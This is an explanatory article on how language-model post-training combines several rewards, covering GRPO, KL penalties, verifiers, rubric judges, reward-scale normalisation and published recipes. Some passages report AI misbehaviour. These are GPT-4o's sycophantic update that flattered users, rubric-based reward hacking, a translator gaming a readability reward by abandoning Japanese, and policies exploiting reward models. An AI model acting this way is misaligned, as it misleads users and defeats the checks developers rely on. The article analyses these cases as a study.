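# Combining several rewards in language-model post-training

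## How a language model is trained on rewards, and what changes when there are several

In reinforcement learning, developers score a language model's own answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This stage of training comes after pre-training, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. The score of an answer is its reward. Some rewards come from a verifier, a program or reference check that decides whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Others come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people (or an AI system standing in for them) would rate the answer.

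Developers usually want a model's answers to be correct, safe, concise and liked by users, and they may have a separate score for each quality. But each training update moves the model's parameters in a single direction, so the scores have to be combined into one signal at some point before the update. How they are combined affects what the model ends up good at, and designers can't reliably predict the result from the weights they give the scores.

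### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training as a loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the policy's parameters based on those scores. The loop then repeats with new responses, often thousands of times.

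Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published settings that show the scale of training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They first trained a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on rule-based rewards alone. The run lasted 10,400 steps. In each step, the policy answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 answers, called rollouts. The 16 rollouts for the same question form a group.

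Once every rollout has a reward, the algorithm compares it with the rest of its group. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which turns the reward $r_i$ of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ into an advantage $A_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely its rewards are spread. The advantage is positive if the answer's reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, trains a second large network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average as its estimate, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

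Only reward differences within the group affect the advantage. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, the formula divides zero by zero. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets the advantage to zero in that case, so the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

The update multiplies the direction in parameter space that would make a response more probable by the response's advantage, so a positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. When a correct answer has a rambling middle, the update therefore makes the rambling more probable too. This matters more with several rewards, because the update does not account for which part of the answer earned which score.

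Training often uses one batch of rollouts for more than one update, and the policy has changed by the later updates. GRPO therefore computes the ratio between a response's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Guo and colleagues found that setting $\epsilon$ too low cut off the gradient for many tokens, while setting it too high risked instability.

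### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many recipes also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a prompt $x$ it is the average, over responses $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes, of the gap between the policy's log-probability and the reference model's:

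$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture from the course that accompanies his book, derives the ideal solution to that problem. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If $r$ is a weighted sum of rewards $r_k$ with weights $w_k$, the multiplier splits into one factor per reward:

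$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_k \exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\, r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the rewards draw on a shared allowance for drift. The coefficient $\beta$ controls its overall size and the weights divide it up. (GRPO rescales rewards group by group, so the formula describes it only loosely.)

Where the penalty is applied can also matter. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it separately to the training loss. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the PPO version accumulates over the response and may implicitly penalise length. A designer who uses it may unintentionally add a mild reward for shorter responses.

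The penalty is mainly there to limit over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a measured reward while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives nonsensical text as the typical symptom when the reward comes from a reward model. DeepSeek saw a less obvious form in a run of several hundred steps, where the score from its helpfulness reward model rose while results on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell. For the final DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

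Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty still matters. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the policy could move far from its starting point in stages. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models K2 to K3 have no KL penalty. In a recipe he worked on for terminal-using agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team dropped it. However, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were sparse, with errors increasing over training. But those experiments trained models from scratch and measured drift from the policy that had generated the latest rollouts. They are evidence that a penalty can stabilize training, but they provide little evidence on whether it preserves what a model already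 knew.

Lambert argues that the penalty is used less now because verifiers are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. That seems right, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the penalty out when one of several rewards comes from a reward model.

### Four answers and three rewards

The usual way to train on several rewards, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe it, is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Turning several rewards into one number like this is scalarisation, and its most common form is the weighted sum

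$$r_i = w_1 r_{1,i} + w_2 r_{2,i} + \dots + w_n r_{n,i}$$

In this example with invented numbers, a policy writes four answers to one question. The correctness score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A reward model gives each answer a preference score between 1 and 5. The length score is 0 for an answer within the limit and −1 for one that exceeds it. All three scores have a weight of 1.

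| Answer | Correctness | Preference | Length | Total | Advantage from correctness alone | Advantage from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 | −0.87 | +0.87 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

For correctness alone the mean is 0.5, every answer lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is 0.58, which gives advantages of plus or minus 0.87. For the total the mean is 3, every answer lies 1 away, and the standard deviation is 1.15, which gives 0.87 again. (The standard deviation here divides by $G-1$. That convention matches the numbers in Liu and colleagues' own two-rollout example, where rewards of 0 and 1 become advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Dividing by $G$ would give plus or minus 1 throughout and change no signs.)

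Answer A is correct and short but has a low preference score. Training on correctness makes it more probable, while training on the total makes it less probable. Answer C is wrong and too long but has a high preference score, and the two effects are reversed. The preference scores range more widely than the correctness scores, so they have more influence on the total, even though nobody chose to give them more. With these numbers, A rises above the group's average and C falls below it only if the designer gives correctness a weight above 3.

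Variance is, roughly, the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. In the example, correctness and length each have a variance of 0.33, and preference has a variance of 3.33. Correlation measures whether two scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (always together). Correctness and length have a correlation of 0. Preference and length have a correlation of −0.95, because the answers that the reward model scores highly are also the ones that are too long.

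The two properties interact. The total has a variance of only 1.33, less than that of preference alone, because an answer that gains in preference loses much of that gain on length. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the underlying identity that the variance of a total depends on how each pair of rewards varies together as well as on each reward's own variance. GRPO divides by the square root of the total's variance, so correlations between rewards change the size of the update.

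### Why one objective falls while another rises

When a developer adds a preference reward and the model's accuracy in mathematics drops, there are three possible explanations. The most obvious is a trade-off between giving answers people like and giving correct ones, but the other two have different remedies.

The objectives may really conflict. Hu and colleagues trained agents to carry out a user's task with software tools while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output. An agent that avoids its tools is safe from the attack but fails to do the job. A model is on the Pareto front when it can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. The developer can then only choose which trade-off on the front to prefer.

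Hu and colleagues also compared coding models by the share of problems solved and by the share of correct programs that ran faster than a reference solution. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO reached 15.8% and 44.7%, while the same base model trained with their own method reached 24.1% and 51.4%. The GRPO model therefore lies short of the front, and a conflict between correctness and speed cannot explain why it was worse on both measures. The high-speed end of their front is much less certain. It includes a model with 0.5 billion parameters that scored 67.9% on speed, but that model solved only 4% of 228 problems, so the figure is based on nine programs at most.

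The second possibility is misweighting, where an outcome that is better on both objectives exists but the combined signal steers the policy elsewhere. Answer A above is a small example, a good answer that training on the total makes less likely. One cause is a difference in scale between the rewards, and another is a difference in difficulty between the objectives. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often maximises the easy one whatever the assigned weights. The developer can fix misweighting by changing how the rewards enter the signal, without accepting a lower standard on any objective.

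The remaining possibility is forgetting. An ability can decay because nothing in the current training maintains it, even if no reward pushes against it. In an early example, OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction back into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning (2022) to repair losses on public language benchmarks. More recently, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor*, which Lambert summarises, that forgetting closely follows the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on the new task, because the model learns from its own responses and so tends towards solutions close to the original. Reinforcement learning still causes some forgetting, and the findings suggest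 keeping the old tasks in the training mix or limiting how far the model drifts from the original.

These three can look identical on a chart of benchmark scores, and over-optimisation can resemble any of them. DeepSeek attributed its falling Codeforces results to flaws in the helpfulness reward model that the policy had learned to exploit. That may well be correct, but a policy trained only on preference scores could also lose some programming skill because nothing in training rewards it, and two diverging curves are consistent with both explanations. Putting a coding reward back into the same run would help distinguish them. If programming recovered and people still liked the answers as much, there was no real conflict between coding and helpfulness.

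The same doubt applies to another DeepSeek experiment. The team added a reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language, since its models tended to mix English and Chinese. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent, barely changed math scores and slightly lowered coding scores. Because the test compared only runs with and without the reward, it doesn't show whether this tradeoff between readability and coding was necessary. A smaller weight might have kept the language consistent without lowering coding scores.

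## The kinds of reward in use and how published recipes combine them

The effect of a weight depends on the score it multiplies. A set of tests returns pass or fail, while a reward model can return almost any number. Some scores differ between rollouts in a group more often than others, which matters because GRPO learns only from differences within the group. Each kind of score also has its own typical mistakes, which a policy will learn to exploit if training goes on long enough.

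### Verifiers

A verifier usually scores a mathematical answer or a program as 1 or 0. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early version in which the model had to put its answer in a box, where a rule could find it, and a compiler ran test cases on its programs. DeepSeek used rules like these wherever it could, because a policy has little room to manipulate them.

Automatic checks still score some responses wrongly. A correct answer outside the required answer box can score 0, and a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number scores 1. A program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong, so developers have to check the tests too. For the software-repair tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek accepted a test environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before.

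Pass/fail rewards are also sparse. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, about 19% of groups of 16 rollouts will be all correct and provide no learning signal. At 99% accuracy, the figure is 85%. The Chinese company Moonshot AI addressed this when selecting training problems for its Kimi K2 model. It measured how often the fine-tuned model solved each problem and kept only those of moderate difficulty (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025).

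Verifiers can also check whether a response follows some instructions, such as a word limit or a required heading. Moonshot used code for these and a language-model judge for instructions that need interpretation. It added another check to catch false claims in responses about having followed an instruction, which suggests that judges sometimes accept such claims.

### Preference models and user feedback

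A preference reward model's score is continuous, so two rollouts almost never tie and nearly every group yields a training signal. But sixteen equally good responses will still get slightly different scores, and if this is the only reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales those differences, including the noise, to the same size as differences in a group whose responses vary widely in quality.

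Developers usually train a preference reward model on many comparisons between pairs of responses. The model can learn from these comparisons to give higher scores for superficial features, such as length or certain kinds of formatting. DeepSeek tried to make its V3 reward model harder to exploit by training it on the reasoning behind each judgement as well as the final score. DeepSeek also used the model to compare free-form answers with a reference, which is closer to verification than to judging preference.

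User feedback is a more direct record of what people like, but it covers only the responses that users chose to rate. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is binary and gives no reason. New rollouts have no user ratings, so a developer needs a way to extend old ratings to new text. The most obvious way is a reward model that predicts how users would rate it.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and began withdrawing the update three days after release. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting this behaviour. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.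 OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the feedback reward, so how much it contributed is unclear.

OpenAI's tests with real users did not catch the problem. They measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared much of the new reward's bias. OpenAI acknowledges that how it weights its reward signals relative to each other shapes the final model's behaviour, but it published none of the weights.

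### Rubric judges

A rubric judge is a language model that decides which criteria on a written list a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions that a simple answer check can't grade. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write a separate rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common error to avoid).

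In what they call explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately. If $c_j$ is 1 when response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

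One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid the complications of overcorrection. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so its weights add up to 5.3.

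Suppose a response applies the formula correctly, uses all the patient's data and recommends the full dose of 780. It meets one essential criterion and one important one, so it scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. Another important criterion requires the calculation followed by the reduced dose. A lenient judge might accept the calculation alone, which would raise the score to 0.45. The response would then get nearly half the available reward while recommending a dose that the rubric was written to discourage.

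Dividing a rubric score by the rubric's total weight makes scores comparable between questions with different rubrics. With GRPO, the division has no effect when the rubric is the only reward, because every rollout in a group is scored with the same rubric and the constant cancels out. When a designer adds a second reward, however, the division determines the size of the rubric score relative to that reward.

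The alternative is implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric, with its labels, and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The rating is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This avoids tuning numerical weights but hides how the judge traded one criterion against another. Implicit aggregation gave the better results overall.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

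| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating guided by a rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, is for rubrics measured against the rating that had no reference answer. The benefit appears smaller in the table, about four points, when the judge has a reference answer in both cases. HealthBench also grades by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing in the main comparison, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge rewards. A relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test,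 is better evidence that the model learned something more general.

Surprisingly, weighting the criteria by importance did not appear to help. A model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with the full rubrics. The paper gives no error margins for this test, so that difference may be noise. Having more criteria apparently helped, since keeping only the essential ones lowered the score to 34.9%.

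Rubrics usually give a denser signal than a verifier because partial credit allows many possible scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, makes the scores finer by grading each criterion from 0 to 4. But a criterion that every rollout meets adds nothing to this signal. *RuACT* (2026) generates more specific versions of such a criterion and keeps up to three that some rollouts in the group pass and others fail. The new criteria share the original's weight, so they allow a finer comparison without making that requirement count for more.

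Rubric judges tend to be too generous towards responses that mention the right things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents judges giving full credit when a response met only one half of a two-part criterion, or when it listed several examples but the criterion required explaining at least three. When three judges rated the responses without a rubric, the trained model beat the model before training only on completeness and did worse on every other dimension, including overall quality. Most likely the model had learned to include whatever a checklist might ask for.

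The choice of judge also affects how serious the problem looks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared an untrained model with a rubric-trained one on coverage of the expected content and on criteria from physicians. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, training raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered the physician score by 28.1. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the physician score fell by only 8.2. A developer who tests a model with a judge from that family could easily miss most of the drop in the physician score.

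### Rewards for length, format and language

The remaining rewards take little compute and control how a response looks. Programs can calculate most of them without checking whether the answer is good, so they are useful only alongside something that measures the response's content.

A format reward is usually binary. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose format reward checks that the response has special markers around parts such as the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's language reward is the fraction of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, and a response can get the maximum on both rewards even if its answer is wrong.

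Some of these rewards are easy to satisfy. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on clinical decisions for hospital patients, has an optional reward that counts signs of step-by-step reasoning and reaches its maximum at three. The signs include bullet points and transition words, so a policy could earn the full reward without reasoning any better. The project also has an optional repetition penalty, which rises continuously with the share of three-word sequences that have already appeared in the response.

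Rewards that penalize length may discourage thinking that a hard problem needs. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2, with a reduced length penalty. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Speciale scored 96.0% with about 23,000 tokens per answer, while the standard model scored 93.1% with about 16,000. On Codeforces programming contests, its rating was 2701 instead of 2386, with answers nearly twice as long. Speciale was also trained only on reasoning tasks, with additional data and a separate reward method for mathematical proofs, so the reduced penalty may not explain the whole difference. However, DeepSeek says that the length constraint limits the standard model's performance, and that it accepted this to make the model cheaper and faster to run.

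### The LongCat-Flash mixture

The Chinese technology company Meituan has published one of the more detailed lists of rewards for a large model. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used six rewards to train the company's LongCat-Flash model on four kinds of prompt in a single run.

| Reward | How the system computes it | Possible values | Prompts that use it |
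|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compares the final answer with a reference | Correct or incorrect | Mathematics |
| Code | Runs the program or applies a check specific to the task | Depends on the check | Code |
| Instructions | Applies rules for format, content or behaviour | Pass or fail; continuous for some data | Instruction following |
| Rubric | Judges each criterion yes or no and takes a weighted average, but gives 0 if the response fails any essential criterion | 0 to 1 | Instruction following, writing |
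| Preference | Rescales the output of a separate reward model | 0 to 1, continuous | Writing |
| Length | Gives 1 up to a reference length, then a quadratic decline | 0 to 1, continuous | Mathematics, code, writing |

The rubric rule is much stricter than the one Gunjal and colleagues used. The response that recommended 780 milliequivalents would score 0 because it fails an essential criterion. The rule protects the most important requirements but makes the reward sparser. If every rollout fails an essential criterion, a near miss gets the same score of 0 as a hopeless answer.

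Bai and colleagues set the reference length for each prompt by sampling several responses from the base model and averaging the lengths of the successful ones, so harder problems generally allow longer responses. Small overruns reduce the reward only slightly because the decline is quadratic. If the base model never succeeds at a prompt, there is no such average, and the description of the reward doesn't cover this case.

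No rollout receives all six rewards because most of them would be meaningless on most prompts. A short story has no reference answer or tests, and a proof-of-concept program doesn't need a score for literary style. This works with GRPO because all the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt and so are scored with the same set of rewards.

The mix of prompts then acts as another set of weights. If the four kinds of prompt were equally common, length would affect three quarters of the groups, rubrics half of them and the preference model a quarter. Doubling the share of writing prompts would give the preference model more influence over the final policy, even with the same coefficients. Bai and colleagues do not give the actual shares.

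The designers normalise each reward separately, apply whitening (a linear transformation that makes the signals uncorrelated and gives each unit variance) to the rewards that occur together, and sum the results with equal weights. On a mathematics prompt, length would therefore count for as much as correctness, except that the designers reduce the length reward when the main task score is below 0.5. They mention a similar reduction for instruction-following prompts, although their inventory lists no length reward there. They don't give the coefficients of the length penalty or the weights inside the rubrics, so another team could copy the design but not the exact reward.

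### What other recipes disclose

DeepSeek-V3.2 also mixes different kinds of task in one stage of reinforcement learning. For reasoning and agent tasks, it uses a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. For general tasks, a generative reward model judges each response against a rubric written for that prompt. LongCat-Flash instead divides this job between a rubric and a preference model on writing prompts.

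DeepSeek trains its search agents with both kinds of reward. Some prompts have answers that DeepSeek verified in advance, while others come from its helpfulness data and have rubrics covering several aspects of quality. DeepSeek aims to reward both factual reliability and practical usefulness, but here too each prompt gets the kind of reward that suits it.

DeepSeek's description of V3.2's post-training doesn't give the weights for the length and language terms or the balance between general and reasoning prompts. It does give the advantage formula, which subtracts the group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Groups with widely spread rewards therefore produce larger advantages, and the scale of each reward matters more than usual. DeepSeek also found that different domains work best with different strengths of KL penalty, so the balance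 between rewards and drift from the reference model varies within the run.

Kimi K2 uses a wider range of rewards. These include verifiers for mathematics, code and instruction following, and a judge that Moonshot trained to find sentences that make factual claims the context doesn't support. For safety, another model writes adversarial prompts for the policy, and a judge uses a task-specific rubric to decide whether each attack succeeded. The safety label is binary, so a response that narrowly resists an attack gets the same label as a firm and helpful refusal.

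For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 acts as its own critic, comparing its responses in pairs to rank them. It uses a core rubric of general values, rules against reward hacking and human-written rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. A ranking doesn't measure absolute quality, so the best of several poor stories still comes first. The model may also prefer its own habits. Moonshot tries to limit this by continually retraining the critic on tasks with verifiable answers, but this may help less with style than with facts.

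Moonshot can mark some of K2's rubrics as mandatory, but otherwise lets the critic model weigh them against its own priorities, so the weighting can change as the critic changes during training. The description of these rewards gives no numbers for balancing them against the verified tasks. Moonshot has since released a newer model, K3.

Smaller projects can be more open about how they combine rewards. *CLR-voyance* sums its clinical rubric score, a binary format reward and a reward for tags, each with a weight of 1. Correct formatting therefore earns as much as a perfect clinical score. This may do little harm once every rollout has the right format, because the format reward then cancels out within the group. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, combines its rubric score with a binary reward for the final answer using one adjustable coefficient. A response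 that makes a listed error loses credit for both.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, shows how much the auxiliary terms mattered during training. Its agents receive a task score minus penalties for malformed tool calls, repeated calls and calls to tools that don't exist. For the agent that specialises in knowledge work, the average task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, while the average after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%.

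The agent's training reward improved by 21.3 points, but only 11 of those came from doing the tasks better. The rest came from avoiding penalties, which lowered its reward by 10.4 points on average at the start and 0.1 at the end. By then almost every rollout avoided the penalties, so they provided little training signal, even if their coefficients had never changed.

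## How unequal reward scales decide which reward is learned

A reward that hardly varies within a group has little influence on GRPO's update, as happened with the tool-call penalties late in K2-Horizon's training. The more common problem is that one reward varies much more than the others and so largely determines which answers become more probable, even when all the rewards have the same weight.

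### Why the reward with the largest spread dominates

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each reward and the advantage when GRPO is applied to a sum of rewards. Suppose the rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$ have standard deviations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$, and their sum has standard deviation $\sigma$. GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the group's mean from the sum and dividing by $\sigma$. Neither step changes correlations, so the advantage has the same correlation with each reward as the sum does.

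The covariance of two quantities is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and covariances add up. The covariance of $R_i$ with the sum is therefore its own variance plus its covariance with each of the other rewards. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the paper's first theorem:

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

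The theorem assumes a very large group. In a group of 8 or 16 rollouts, the same formula applies to the group's own variances and covariances, which fluctuate from prompt to prompt.

If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their variances add up to 26, so $\sigma$ is about 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then 1/5.10, or 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10, or 0.98. If both rewards follow a normal distribution, an answer that is above average on the second reward gets a positive advantage about 94% of the time. An answer that is above average on the first reward gets one about 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

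To fix this, Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which centres and scales each reward separately within the group before adding them up. In the example, both rewards then have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. An answer that is above average on a given reward gets a positive advantage 75% of the time.

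A designer could try to get the same result by setting the weights by hand. Multiplying a reward by a weight multiplies its standard deviation by the same factor, so under GRPO the effective weight of an uncorrelated reward is its nominal weight times its standard deviation. A weight of 5 on the first reward would balance the two, but standard deviations change during training. A pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when the policy passes half the time and 0.1 when it passes 99% of the time, so a weight that balanced the rewards at the start can be badly wrong later.

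Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek did for V3.2, doesn't solve this problem. The division rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it doesn't change the correlations.

A reward can also have a large spread just because it is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with a simple policy that chose among 50 actions. Three rewards were highest for broadly the same actions, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because most of its signal was noise from the noisiest one, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

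### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, an automatic score for translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The readability scores varied more throughout training. As a separate check, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

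| Training | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. Asked to translate a passage about technology and working from home, it wrote a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The same thing happened with translation into Chinese. The Llama model failed to write Chinese 14.7% of the time before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

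However, most of the damage came from a faulty readability reward. When the researchers added a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese, GRPO's failures fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate with the same penalty was 74.0%. So per-reward normalisation limited the harm from the faulty reward, but fixing the reward helped nearly as much and left little for normalisation to add.

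Normalising within each group may not be essential either. In another test, the researchers measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those fixed values to normalise. This also prevented the problem, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They concluded that the important thing is to give each reward a reasonable scale. But the fixed version needs an extra pass over the data and can go wrong when typical scores differ between kinds of text. For Llama's Japanese translations, the average readability score was 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media.

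The win rates call for some caution. A Qwen model trained with MO-GRPO won 88.8% of comparisons, although its accuracy score was the same as the untrained model's and its readability score was only 0.01 higher. The judge therefore preferred its translations for qualities that the two rewards barely measured. No people rated the translations. Unequal reward scales also caused less trouble in larger models. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO improved readability without lowering accuracy.

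Giving rewards equal influence can also mean that the model learns little. In a test on general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference model that tends to score long answers higher with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the preference score and lowered the length score, while MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. They consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict and both matter, but a developer may disagree after paying for a training run that changed so little.

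### How GDPO works

GDPO uses the same idea but also weights each reward and normalises once more at the end. Liu and colleagues calculate the advantage in three steps.

1. For each prompt, they normalise every reward $k$ across the group, so that rollout $j$ gets

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k^{(1)},\dots,r_k^{(G)})}{\text{std}(r_k^{(1)},\dots,r_k^{(G)})}$$

2. They multiply each normalised reward by its weight and add the results:

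$$A_{\text{sum}}^{(j)} = w_1 A_1^{(j)} + \dots + w_n A_n^{(j)}$$

3. They subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The last step, batch normalisation, keeps the size of the update stable. With four uncorrelated rewards and equal weights, the sum has twice the standard deviation of a single normalised reward, so without this step, adding rewards would act like raising the learning rate. Liu and colleagues found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge. The sums already average zero within each group, so subtracting the batch mean changes nothing. The step therefore only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, whereas GRPO uses a separate number for each group.

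The four invented answers from earlier illustrate the first two steps. Answer A was correct and short but scored low on preference, while answer C was wrong and too long but scored high.

| Answer | Correctness, normalised | Preference, normalised | Length, normalised | Sum | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.87 | −1.10 | +0.87 | +0.64 | −0.87 |
| B | +0.87 | +0.55 | −0.87 | +0.55 | +0.87 |
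| C | −0.87 | +1.10 | −0.87 | −0.64 | +0.87 |
| D | −0.87 | −0.55 | +0.87 | −0.55 | −0.87 |

With per-reward normalisation, both correct answers get positive advantages and both wrong ones get negative advantages. Normalisation does this by stopping the preference score from outweighing the other two rewards, without giving correctness extra weight. Correlation between the rewards still affects their influence, which CorrGRPO and whitening try to correct.

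### Does GRPO lose distinctions between answers?

Liu and colleagues prefer GDPO for a different reason. They argue that GRPO loses information because it gives the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards.

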